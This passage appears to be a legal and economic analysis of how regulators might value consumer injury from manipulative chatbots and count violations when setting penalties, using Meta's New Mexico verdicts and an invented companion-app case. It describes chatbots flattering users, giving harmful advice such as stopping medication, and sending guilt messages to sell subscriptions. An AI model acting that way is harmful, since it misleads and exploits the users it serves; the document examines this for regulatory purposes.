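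Dependence harms people largely through its consequences, such as unwanted fees, lost time and neglected friends. An agency that has already counted those losses should add a further sum for dependence only if it can identify a harm the other figures leave out, such as distress when the person tries to stop.

### What users gain

The agency has to weigh any injury against the benefits of the practice. Since most chatbot users pay nothing, the price doesn't show what the service is worth to them. Economists instead measure willingness to accept. A researcher might offer participants different sums to give up chatbots for a month, and carry out some of the offers so that people have a reason to answer honestly. If half of those offered $40 accept, the median value is $40 a month.

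Collis, who ran the Facebook experiments described above, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson used this approach in 2025. Their participants wanted $98 on average to give up generative AI for a month. Across 82 million adult users in the United States, that amounts to about $97 billion for 2024. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the annual value at $172 billion by early that year.

Such totals don't answer the legal question. The agency wants to stop one practice, so only the benefits of that practice count. Suppose subscribers to the companion app would want $60 to give it up for a month as it is, and $57 if it were honest. The flattery is then worth $3 a month to each of them, or $6 million a month across two million subscribers. The other $57 isn't a benefit of the flattery, because subscribers would still get it from an honest app.

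The amount people ask for to give up an app can also rise with dependence. Someone who can't face an evening without the app may want $500 to give it up, partly to make up for the pain of stopping. One way to check is to ask her again after a month away. If she now wants $100, the first answer was a poor guide to how much good the app did her. Conversely, Allcott and colleagues point out that people can overuse a product and still gain a great deal from it. They compare their figure of $20.3 billion in annual losses from overusing social media with estimates that single platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year.

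Individual answers can also mislead when people use a product mainly because everyone else does. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Leonardo Bursztyn and others on social media users in this position. Each would demand money to quit while others stayed, yet the value turns negative once the researchers count the cost to those left out. The value of a chatbot depends less on whether other people use it, but a student might still insist on keeping one only because her classmates have it, and prefer that nobody did.

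### Whether a taste for flattery counts as a benefit

Companies can show that users like agreeable chatbots, as OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update did before its release. A company may argue that this settles the matter, because people are entitled to enjoy praise and a regulator that discounts their enjoyment is replacing their judgment with its own. This argument has considerable merit. Nobody thinks a greeting card harms its reader by exaggerating, and many people open a companion app for comfort.

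The argument depends on users knowing what they are getting. A subscriber who asks for encouragement and receives it has gained something. Another subscriber might ask whether her business plan is sound and be pleased when the chatbot calls it brilliant, because she thinks it has judged the plan. Her pleasure has some value while it lasts, but it is not evidence that she wanted flattery.

An agency can measure informed preferences by explaining a trait such as flattery, showing people examples from their own chats and letting them choose a version for the next month. Suppose 30 of every 100 subscribers choose the flattering version and value it at $4 a month more than the honest one, while the other 70 value the honest one at $6 more. Giving all 100 only the flattering version benefits the first group by $120 a month and costs the second $420, for a net loss of $300. Thumbs-up ratings could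 hide this loss, because all 100 might rate the flattering replies highly.

The choice also matters for the remedy. If the company could offer a clearly labelled setting, the 30 would keep what they like and the 70 would get what they thought they were buying. An agency considering such an order would only need to weigh the losses the setting itself would cause, such as the cost of building it. A company could fairly object that some comfort works only when people don't examine it too closely. That may be true of a kind word after a bad day, which an agency has little reason to pursue, but it is a weak defence for a chatbot that tells someone to stop taking her tablets.

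### Should an agency price emotional harm at all?

Some people think an agency should leave distress, loneliness and humiliation out of its dollar figures. These harms have no market price, so estimates come from surveys and can range from a few dollars to tens of thousands. The 1980 Unfairness Statement says that emotional effects will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, which reflects a reasonable fear that officials would punish anything that upset somebody. Legitimate activities such as fiction and sport also cause distress. One moral objection is that a price can look like permission, so a company that has budgeted $50 for each user it drives to despair may consider the matter closed. Another is that prices based on what people can afford to pay would value poor people's misery less than rich people's.

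If an agency doesn't put a dollar value on a harm, it often ends up treating that harm as zero. When the agency weighs injury against benefits, the company will claim billions of dollars in consumer value, much of it from enjoyment, comfort and convenience. Those are feelings too, and the surveys used to value them are no more exact than surveys about distress. If the agency counts the pleasure of talking to a companion chatbot as worth $60 a month, it is hard to see why it should leave out the distress of being unable to stop.

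Courts already put a dollar value on suffering. In March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided in *K.G.M. v. Meta* that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million. Allcott and colleagues describe it as the first to reach trial out of thousands of social media addiction cases. The award can't be treated as an average for millions of users, because lawyers choose the first cases for their strength and jurors see one person's life in detail. A practical way to address the objection about income is to use one value for everyone, as the Department of Transportation does.

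The objection about false precision is harder to answer, and it should affect how an agency presents its evidence. The agency can first report emotional harm in units that people can check, such as how many users lost sleep, for how many weeks, and how many more than in the comparison group. It can then give a range of dollar values to weigh against the benefits, and state its assumptions. The refund claim should stay separate and rest on payments and documented losses, so that a judge who rejects the dollar values for emotional harm can still order the company to return the $120.

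## Counting violations and setting a penalty

A civil penalty is usually the number of violations multiplied by a dollar amount, whereas a refund depends on what consumers lost. Legislatures tend to set a maximum amount per violation without defining what counts as one violation. It could be each person misled, false statement, message, purchase or day, and the choice can change the total more than any estimate of harm.

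The subscriber in the opening example lost $120 in fees. Suppose her state allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. If misleading one person is one violation, the company can owe at most $5,000 for her. If each of the six monthly charges after she tried to cancel is a violation, the maximum is $30,000. Counting each of her 130 evenings in the app raises it to $650,000, and counting ten flattering replies an evening raises it to $6.5 million.

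### The child-safety verdict against Meta

New Mexico recently won two large awards against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and how the juries counted violations matters for chatbots. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October are using the first case as their template, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

In that first case, the state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for teenagers. On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found 37,500 wilful violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. It applied the maximum of $5,000 twice, as Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026) reported in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*, once for unfair or deceptive practices and once for unconscionable ones, which took unfair advantage of children's inexperience:

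**37,500 violations × 2 claims × $5,000 = $375 million**

A briefing to legislators from the New Mexico Department of Justice describes the same verdict as 75,000 separate violations.

The state's lawyers had used the same formula to ask for more than $2 billion. Their count was the average number of teenagers using the service, which Dinzeo and colleagues give as 208,700 and KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* gives as 207,800. The jury accepted the state's rate but reduced the count by 82%, to 37,500. It did not explain that number in court, but one juror, Linda Payton, told the Associated Press that the jurors had compromised on how many teenagers were affected. In the report carried by Newsday (2026), she also said she thought each child was worth the maximum.

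According to KANW, 37,500 is a quarter of New Mexico's teenagers, which implies that the state has about 150,000 teenagers. That is well below the number of monthly users in the state's calculation. Some teenagers may have had several accounts, and some users may have given the wrong age. A chatbot company's user figures could have the same problems, so an agency that wants to count people should first remove duplicate accounts.

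Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a public nuisance claim without a jury from May 4 to May 22 (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. The money is meant to pay for dealing with the harm, and the amount did not depend on a count of violations. Treatment for young people will receive $420 million (Michigan Public, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026), and the rest covers prevention, screening and other costs over five years. The state had asked for $953 million (Koch, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*, 2026).

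The $942 million figure in many reports is the sum of the two awards. An agency should not cite it as a penalty for 37,500 violations, because 60% of it is the estimated cost of a remedy.

The August ruling also requires Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its AI chatbots (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). But Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because doing so could infringe the company's First Amendment rights. Meta said it would appeal the verdict and the ruling.

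Nearly all the other states settled. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $18B settlement with states over teen social media addiction* (2026). News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) puts the maximum at $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and some territories. That is roughly $55 per resident, compared with about $450 per resident in New Mexico from the two awards. The settlement ended a trial in Oakland before a verdict, so it gives other courts no method for counting violations, and its size also reflects how much each side feared losing.

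### The $25 billion privacy penalty

New Mexico's other case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data harvested from about 87 million Facebook profiles. On September 25, 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading. The jurors multiplied the number of misleading statements by the size of their potential audience in New Mexico (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*).

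The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) reports a count of 43,899,720 wilful unfair or deceptive practices, plus five unconscionable ones. The larger figure implies an average potential audience of about 1.69 million per statement. New Mexico had 2.1 million residents in 2020, of whom 1.4 million were active on Facebook.

At $5,000 per violation, the maximum penalty was about $219.5 billion, more than Meta's revenue in some recent years. On October 21, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the violations justified the maximum, but he reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion, or about $79 per violation.

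According to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, the judge's reasons were mainly about Meta's conduct. Its executives made the 26 statements over more than 11 years and continued after employees warned that the company couldn't keep its promises. After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Apps tied to misuse accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. These facts support a high rate, but alone they don't justify choosing $570 over $300 or $800.

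The same facts would have allowed very different maximum penalties if the jury had used another unit:

| Unit of violation | Approximate count | Maximum at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statement | 26 | $130,000 |
| Day, over 11 years | 4,000 | $20 million |
| New Mexican whose data a suspect app touched | 1.1 million | $5.5 billion |
| Active Facebook user | 1.4 million | $7 billion |
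| Resident | 2.1 million | $10.5 billion |
| Statement multiplied by its potential audience | 43.9 million | $219.5 billion |

Even after the judge's reduction, the award is more than twice what the law would allow for one violation per resident. If an appeals court decided that each resident could count only once, the penalty could not exceed $10.5 billion.

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, raised this objection with Knauth and Novak Jones, asking, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" It could happen more than once, since someone who ignored a promise in 2010 might have relied on a similar one in 2018. But it is hard to believe that 26 statements each misled the same person separately.

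### Whether anyone saw the statements

At a hearing on October 1, Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson also objected that the jury had not found that any New Mexican heard or saw the statements, or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy* (2026). The state replied that Facebook's public statements had deceived the whole population, including people who didn't use Facebook. It reads the law as allowing a penalty for each time someone in New Mexico may have seen a misleading statement. Mathew wrote that the company had "systematically broadcast" its false claims, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That description supports counting the statements' potential audience rather than only the people proven to have seen them.

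The Unfair Practices Act helps the state prove liability because it covers statements that may deceive or tend to deceive people, as well as those that do. It is less helpful for counting violations, because a legislature can forbid a misleading advertisement before anyone has seen it without settling whether an advertisement seen by 100,000 people is one violation or 100,000. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the most vulnerable part of the judgment was counting violations without proof that a particular person saw or relied on a statement.

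An agency suing a chatbot company could avoid much of this dispute because the company's records should show which accounts loaded the sign-up page and which received a particular reply. The company could still argue that some users did not read what was on their screens, but the agency would be counting messages delivered to real people instead of estimating an audience. In the Facebook case, by contrast, one of the statements appeared in a 2010 newspaper article by Mark Zuckerberg, and no list exists of the New Mexicans who read it.

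Meta says it is confident it will win on appeal. Attorney General Raúl Torrez expects the process to take three or four years, and 15% annual interest adds about $3.75 billion a year until Meta pays. Daryl Lim, a professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, told Knauth and Novak Jones that the size of the award alone does not mean a court will overturn it, because state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

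### California's method

California courts have more experience with large counts. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia salespeople who made several false statements on each visit, the state's supreme court counted the customers misled rather than the individual statements. Later courts have started from that approach and looked for a unit that suits the conduct. In a case about misleading price comparisons on Overstock's website, for example, a judge counted violations by the day and ordered the company to pay $6.8 million.

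In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, California alleged that the company had misled doctors and patients by understating the risks of its surgical mesh for pelvic conditions. In 2020 a trial judge counted the deceptive communications the company had circulated in the state, such as brochures and the instructions packed with the devices. He found 153,351 violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of its False Advertising Law. The same communication could break both laws. The judge set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, for a total of $344 million.

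In 2022 an appeals court removed about $42 million of this, the part for sales representatives' conversations with doctors, because the state had no evidence of what the representatives had said. The court upheld the other $302 million.

The count in Johnson & Johnson was based on communications the state could document, whereas New Mexico's jury counted people who might have encountered a statement. If California used New Mexico's method and treated each of its 39 million residents as the audience for one misleading statement, the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation would be $97.5 billion.

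The appeals court's decision about the missing conversations could help an agency suing over a chatbot, because a chat, unlike a sales visit, leaves a transcript of the exact text each user received. But the decision could hurt an agency that has read only a sample, because such an agency can't produce the wording of every reply it wants to count. It would need to persuade the court that a random sample and a corrected classifier are adequate evidence for the rest. That would be easier for identical text, such as the "honest advice" promise, than for replies that all differ.

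### Setting the rate

If the unit of counting produces too many violations, a judge can correct for that by lowering the rate per violation. In federal cases under section 5, the maximum rate is $53,088 per violation, which the FTC set in its January 2025 inflation adjustment. When a company continuously fails to comply with a rule, each day counts as a separate violation. If days were the only unit, two years of non-compliance would carry a maximum penalty of about $38.8 million.

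The factors in section 5 can move the rate up or down:

- **Culpability.** A company that moved its cancellation link after a test showed fewer people would find it is more culpable than one that made the page confusing by accident.
- **Past conduct.** An earlier settlement over the same practice makes a higher penalty easier to justify.
- **Ability to pay and the effect on the business.** An AI company may have high revenue and still lose money, so a judge would need its cash, debts and expected funding as well as its sales.
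- **Other matters as justice may require.** Besides consumers' losses, a judge can consider the company's gains and any refunds it has already made.

California's list is similar, and also includes how long the misconduct lasted and how persistent it was.

These factors can bring the rate far below the maximum. In the 1970s, *Reader's Digest* sent out nearly 18 million promotional letters containing imitation cheques and bonds, in breach of an FTC order. The company argued that each bulk mailing was one violation, but in 1981 a federal appeals court held that each letter was, which put the maximum penalty at about $179 billion. The court still upheld a penalty of only $1.75 million, just under 10 cents a letter. The factors it said should determine the amount included injury to the public and the benefits to the violator.

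Amazon's $1 billion penalty over Prime was also small per person, at about $29 for each of the 35 million affected customers. The parties agreed to that penalty in a settlement, so no judge worked out the rate.

Harm mattered more in the government's case against Dish Network, a satellite television company responsible for more than 65 million illegal telemarketing calls. A trial judge ordered the company to pay $280 million, or about $4 a call. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the penalty recalculated because the judge had started from the company's ability to pay. The court said the judge should start from the harm and could then raise the penalty to reflect the chance that violations escape detection. The parties later settled for $210 million.

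Suppose an agency estimates that a chatbot's pleas to stay cost subscribers $10 million, and that regulators catch about one such practice in four. Under the Seventh Circuit's approach, $40 million would be a reasonable starting point for the total the company should pay. If the company has already refunded $10 million, the penalty could be the remaining $30 million. The one-in-four figure would be hard to prove, but the company and the judge can at least see how it affects the total.

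### Due process and excessive fines

A company can also ask a court to reduce a penalty that complies with the statute. The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines, which the Supreme Court has interpreted to mean fines grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. Separately, the Court said in *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919) that a statutory penalty violates the due process clause if it is so severe that it is wholly disproportionate and obviously unreasonable.

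The 1919 test gives governments wide latitude in setting penalties. The railway had overcharged two passengers by 66 cents each, and the Court upheld a penalty of $75 for each overcharge, about 114 times the loss. It reasoned that a legislature can base a penalty on the public wrong and doesn't have to match it to one person's injury.

*Williams* involved two penalties, not 43.9 million, and a rate that is reasonable for one violation may become unreasonable when a court multiplies it. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury found that a company had made 1,850,440 illegal automated calls, and the law set damages of at least $500 for each. The Ninth Circuit held that a total of $925 million could violate due process even if $500 for a single call did not, and told the trial judge to reconsider the award. The Seventh Circuit was less sympathetic in the Dish case, writing that a company could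 not complain about a vast maximum penalty that resulted from its vast number of violations.

Meta will probably use the reasoning in *ViSalus*. It can also argue that the state's statute gave it notice of the $5,000 rate, but not that one newspaper article might count as more than a million violations. New Mexico can answer that Facebook chose to address the whole public, and that the judge already set the penalty 89% below the maximum.

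Courts often compare a penalty with those for similar conduct, and here the comparison favours Meta. According to Hendricks, the company paid $459 million to resolve cases from 46 other states and two territories. New Mexico's $25 billion award is about 54 times their combined total. It is also five times the $5 billion fine that the FTC imposed on Facebook in 2019, as Schuettler (2026) noted in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The state can fairly reply that settlements are discounted because they avoid the risk of a trial.

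An agency may not need an estimate of injury to prove a violation, but an estimate is valuable when the court sets the penalty. If Facebook's false promises had cost each New Mexican $50, the total injury would be $105 million, and a $25 billion penalty would be about 238 times as large. At $500 each, the penalty would be about 24 times the injury. Without an estimate, the judge cannot make this comparison. An agency seeking a large penalty from a chatbot company should therefore present its injury figures at trial rather than wait until an appeal makes them necessary.

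### Choosing a unit for a chatbot

Messages are the easiest unit to count in a chatbot's logs, but usually a bad one, because their number depends partly on style. A chatbot that splits its bad advice into three short replies would commit three times as many violations as a chatbot that gives the same advice in one. A few heavy users can also account for most of the total.

Counting people is easier to defend, and the agency can count the users who qualify as exposed under its legal theory. It also answers Goldman's objection, because each person counts only once per practice.

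The main argument against counting one violation per person is that further manipulative messages to the same person add nothing to the penalty, so once a chatbot has pleaded with a subscriber, the company has no extra penalty to fear if it pleads every night. The judge can address this by varying the rate, for example by setting $200 for someone who received one plea and $1,000 for someone who received a hundred. A maximum of $5,000 usually leaves room to do so. Counting each message may still be right if each one takes money from the person, as when a chatbot repeatedly persuades someone to buy virtual gifts.

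Errors in the count can change the penalty by a large amount, whichever unit the agency chooses. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged the equivalent of 100,000 subscribers, but the corrected estimate was 52,000. At $5,000 per person, using the uncorrected count would add $240 million to the maximum penalty.

### Fixed sums and fines based on turnover

Some newer laws make the injury calculation less important by fixing the sum in advance or tying the maximum to a company's size.

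| Law | Who can use it | Amount | Must someone show harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes, but not its value |
| New York's AI companion law | The state attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act | The Competition and Markets Authority | Up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher | No loss figure |
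| EU consumer law, in coordinated cross-border cases | National authorities | A maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | No loss figure |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques | National authorities | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |

SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to an AI. A user can sue only if a breach of these duties injured her. She can then recover at least $1,000 per violation without proving that her injury was worth that much, which makes small claims practical to bring. But the law doesn't define "violation", so courts may have to decide whether missing a reminder on 100 evenings counts as one violation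 or 100. The law also doesn't require honest advice or easy cancellation, so the subscriber in the opening example would probably have to rely on other laws for most of her complaints.

New York's law imposes similar duties and has a clearer unit for counting violations. A company that ignored those duties for a year would face a maximum penalty of about $5.5 million for one continuing violation, whether it had 1,000 users or 100 million. A penalty of that size could close a start-up but would barely affect a large company.

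Fines based on turnover avoid this problem. A British company with worldwide sales of £5 billion could be fined up to £500 million for misleading consumers, and the regulator would not need to count messages or estimate losses first. It would still consider how serious the breach was when setting the amount. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the Replika companion app €5 million in 2025 under another turnover-based law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It based the fine on failures such as the lack of effective age checks, without calculating what users had lost.

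The weakness of a turnover cap is that it depends on the company's size and not on its misconduct. Two companies that mislead the same number of people in the same way can face very different maximums because one of them also sells cloud computing. A free chatbot with millions of users and almost no revenue might face only the minimum cap, even if it did serious harm. For a company as large as Meta, however, a turnover cap can allow a smaller penalty than a count of violations. With annual revenue of a little over $200 billion, Meta would face a maximum of about $20 billion under the British rule, $5 billion less than New Mexico's judge ordered on behalf of 2.1 million people.

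## A full worked calculation and how it would be challenged

A judge in a chatbot case would see the injury estimate, the refund claim and the proposed penalty side by side, and the company's lawyers would look for overlap among the three. An invented case with made-up numbers shows how the calculations fit together.

A companion app has two million users on its free version. Over a year, the company sends 1.8 million of them a total of 50 million guilt-inducing messages, such as "I waited up for you again last night," each followed by an offer to subscribe. It withholds the messages from the other 200,000 users, chosen at random. By the end of the year, 6.0% of the users who got the messages have subscribed, compared with 4.5% of those who didn't. Subscribers paid $60 each, and the company has refunded nothing.

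Users who got the messages also spent an average of five hours more in the app that year than the holdout group. Surveys of how long people had planned to spend there suggest that 30% of the extra time was unwanted. On a health questionnaire, 5.0% of message recipients reported a depressive episode, compared with 4.9% of the holdout group. The agency values an unwanted hour at $10, counts each depressive episode as a loss of 0.05 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and values a QALY at $500,000. State law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, as New Mexico's does.

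| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from extra subscriptions | 1.8 million × 1.5% × $60 | $1.62 million |
| Net revenue from all exposed subscribers | 1.8 million × 6.0% × $60 | $6.48 million |
| Unwanted time | 1.8 million × 5 hours × 30% × $10 | $27 million |
| Extra depressive episodes | 1.8 million × 0.1% × 0.05 × $500,000 | $45 million |
| Maximum penalty per purchase caused | 27,000 × $5,000 | $135 million |
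| Maximum penalty per exposed user | 1.8 million × $5,000 | $9 billion |
| Maximum penalty per message | 50 million × $5,000 | $250 billion |

The estimate of extra subscriptions is the most precise of the injury figures. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance, depends on the subscription rate and size of each group:

**standard error = √(0.060 × 0.940 / 1,800,000 + 0.045 × 0.955 / 200,000) ≈ 0.0005**

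The standard error is 0.05 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the messages raised subscriptions by between 1.4 and 1.6 points. They caused roughly 25,200 to 28,800 purchases, worth about $1.5 million to $1.7 million.

The same formula gives almost the same standard error for depressive episodes, but the effect is fifteen times smaller. The interval for the effect runs from 0 to 0.2 points, which is 0 to 3,600 extra cases, valued at $0 to $90 million.

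### Which figures can be added

To weigh the total injury against the benefits, the agency can add the extra fees, the unwanted time and the depressive episodes, which come to $73.6 million. The total could be as low as about $2 million or as high as about $160 million if the agency uses the lowest or highest hourly values from the earlier section on lost time and the corresponding ends of the other intervals.

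The $6.48 million already includes the $1.62 million, so the agency can't add the two. The other $4.86 million came from 81,000 people who would have subscribed without the messages. For refunds, the agency has to choose one figure based on its legal theory. A plea that makes someone feel guilty may contain no false statement. In that case, the presumption of reliance does not apply and the agency should claim $1.62 million. If the messages had falsely said that the company would delete the character unless the user subscribed, the agency could start from $6.48 million. The company would then use its holdout group to argue for the lower figure.

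In *Proportionality and Due Process*, Stivers (2021) criticised the FTC for claiming companies' total revenue instead of calculating the actual harm, and wrote that courts often awarded far less. Stivers had been a senior FTC economist but wrote the paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. His criticism is persuasive when a good randomised test exists. It is weaker when the company has kept no records that distinguish the customers it misled from the others, because the company's poor records would then count against the agency.

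The court would use only one of the three maximum penalties. Any penalty it sets would be added to the refunds but is not part of the injury. Stivers argued that penalties should bear some relation to consumers' actual harm, which here depends on what the judge accepts as harm. A penalty of $135 million is less than twice the total injury of $73.6 million, but about 83 times the extra fees. The company therefore has a strong reason to contest the time and health estimates, even if the agency never seeks refunds based on them.

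### The defence expert's objections

The expert might first object that the agency counted some losses twice. Some of the subscription fees paid for hours that the agency also counted as lost time, and a user who lost sleep to depression may appear in both the time and health totals. The agency can answer by calculating how much the overlap could be worth. Unwanted time comes to $15 per user, so leaving it out for all 90,000 exposed users who had a depressive episode would remove $1.35 million. Leaving out the fees as well would remove another $1.62 million and still leave more than $70 million. If depressed users had ten times the average unwanted time, the first deduction would be $13.5 million, so the agency should check their actual hours in the logs.

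The same loss can also appear in more than one lawsuit. If a state, the FTC and a private class action all claim the $60 a subscriber paid, each order should credit the company for refunds it has already made under the others.

The expert will say that the few hundred angry users who complained don't represent all 1.8 million. That objection doesn't affect the purchases or the extra hours, which the company's logs record for everyone. It could affect the 30%, because people chose whether to answer the surveys. Suppose each user regretted either all five extra hours or none of them, and those with regrets were twice as likely to respond. A survey result of 30% would then mean a true share of about 18%, and the time loss would fall from $27 million to $16 million. To check for this bias, the agency should draw its sample at random from the full list of users, keep contacting those who don't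 reply, and see whether late responders give different answers.

An agency can also exaggerate an effect by choosing a convenient period. The messages may have persuaded some people to subscribe in March instead of the following January. If the holdout group reached 5.1% during a second year while the exposed group stayed at 6.0%, the lasting effect would be 0.9 points, or 16,200 subscriptions. The agency should fix the period before it sees the results, follow both groups for as long as the holdout lasts, and report the gap for every month.

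The period also affects the $60. People who subscribed out of guilt may have cancelled sooner than other subscribers. If they paid only $40 on average, the loss is $1.08 million. The agency can avoid assuming that every subscriber paid the same by comparing revenue per user in the two groups. In this version of the case, the company collected $3.30 per exposed user and $2.70 per holdout user. Multiplying the 60-cent difference by 1.8 million users gives the correct $1.08 million.

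The objection about benefits is more serious, at least for an unfairness claim. Users wanted 70% of the extra time, or 6.3 million hours, and the table gives those hours no value. If each hour was worth $2 more to the user than what she would have done instead, the benefit is $12.6 million and the net injury falls to $61 million. If the health effect is zero, the injury before benefits is $28.6 million, and a benefit of about $4.54 per wanted hour would cancel it.

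To test for such a benefit, the agency could give a random sample of users a clear setting to turn the messages off. If 80% of them used it, the company would struggle to argue that the messages benefited users.

The defence expert will also say, correctly, that the agency invented the $10 hourly value. The unwanted time is worth about $760,000 at the 28 cents an hour implied by the social media experiment, and nearly $70 million at the FTC's rate for wasted time. The agency can narrow that range by offering users a choice between real money and a year without the messages. If users would give up an average of $4 to avoid the messages, the loss would be $7.2 million. That figure should replace the $27 million, because it already includes the lost time along with any annoyance or enjoyment.

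The expert can point out that the interval for health harm reaches zero. The agency can reply that zero is no more likely than 0.2 points, and that the unfairness test covers likely injury. That is a reasonable argument for stopping the messages but a weak one for ordering the company to pay $45 million. Even if the 1,800 cases are real, their value falls to $9 million at $100,000 per QALY.

The interval is wide partly because the company put only a tenth of its users in the holdout group. If it had split the two million users equally, the interval would have been about 0.04 to 0.16 points. The example also assumes that everyone answered the health questionnaire. If only one user in ten had answered, the interval would have been about −0.2 to 0.4 points. A second trial with larger groups could settle whether the effect exists, though it would be hard to justify sending more people messages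 that may cause depression.

The agency must also say in advance which illness it is looking for. If it compared 20 unrelated illnesses and the messages affected none of them, it would still have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparently significant difference.

### Getting past the judge

In federal court, the judge decides whether an expert may testify. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is scientifically valid and fits the question in the case. A judge can consider whether researchers have tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

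Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now includes this approach. Since 2023 its text has stated that the side calling the expert must show that the expert more likely than not has sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

The estimate of 27,000 extra subscriptions should pass easily, because it comes from a randomised test of the defendant's own product and has a known margin of error. The number of extra hours should pass for the same reason. The $10 value is much more vulnerable, because the Supreme Court held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion when only the expert's word connects it to the data. An economist who had run the experiment with real money would find the value easier to defend than one who had picked a number between two published rates.

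The health estimate uses a standard method, so a judge might admit it and let the two sides argue about the interval. But it would not help an individual user much. In 1995, after the *Daubert* case returned to the Ninth Circuit, that court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. Here the risk rose from 4.9% to 5.0%, so the messages caused only about 2% of the episodes among exposed users. An agency could still use the figure to show harm to the whole group.

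Judges tend to be less strict about admitting evidence when there is no jury, because they can give doubtful evidence little weight. The agency can't count on this, since the trial judge in *Commerce Planet* refused to consider a survey expert even though there was no jury. It may be wise to use separate experts for purchases and health, so that the judge can reject one set of estimates without doubting the other.

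State rules differ. Florida's courts have applied *Daubert* since 2019. California's courts use a different test for new scientific techniques, but a 2012 state supreme court decision also requires trial judges to exclude speculative expert testimony about damages.

### Paying the people harmed

Suppose the judge accepts the estimate and orders refunds of $1.62 million. The holdout group shows how many people the messages persuaded, but not who they were. About one in four of the 108,000 exposed subscribers paid because of the messages. If the company divides the money equally among all of them, each gets $15, and about three-quarters of the money goes to people who would have subscribed anyway.

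The agency can use the timing of purchases to better choose whom to pay. Suppose 36,000 exposed users subscribed within an hour of receiving a message. For the holdout group, the company's software recorded when it would have sent each message, and 1,000 people subscribed within an hour of one of those times, equivalent to 9,000 in a group of 1.8 million. The messages therefore caused about 27,000 of the 36,000 purchases. Paying each of those 36,000 people $45 still costs $1.62 million, but three-quarters of the money now goes to people the messages persuaded.

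Many of them will get nothing if they have to file a claim. FTC staff who studied class action settlements in 2019 found a median claims rate of 9%, close to the one in ten who claimed in the Credit Karma case. If a tenth of the 36,000 claimed $45 each, they would receive $162,000, and under *Figgie* the other $1.46 million would go back to the company. Automatic refunds to the cards people subscribed with would avoid most of this. Some cards will have expired, and a company that sold subscriptions through an app store may not have its customers' payment details, so the order should also cover payments by post or through the store. If money is left, the agency can pay the same people again, up to a total of the $60 each of them lost.

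Where state law allows it, a treatment fund would be more useful than paying $500 to each of the 90,000 exposed users who had an episode of depression, because nobody can identify which of them are the 1,800 extra cases.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

An agency can measure a loss accurately and still find that the company can't repay it. Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company said legal costs had contributed, but that its business would have been unsustainable without them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing Koebler's figures,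 reports that subscriptions brought in $2.8 million a month at their peak, while by August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

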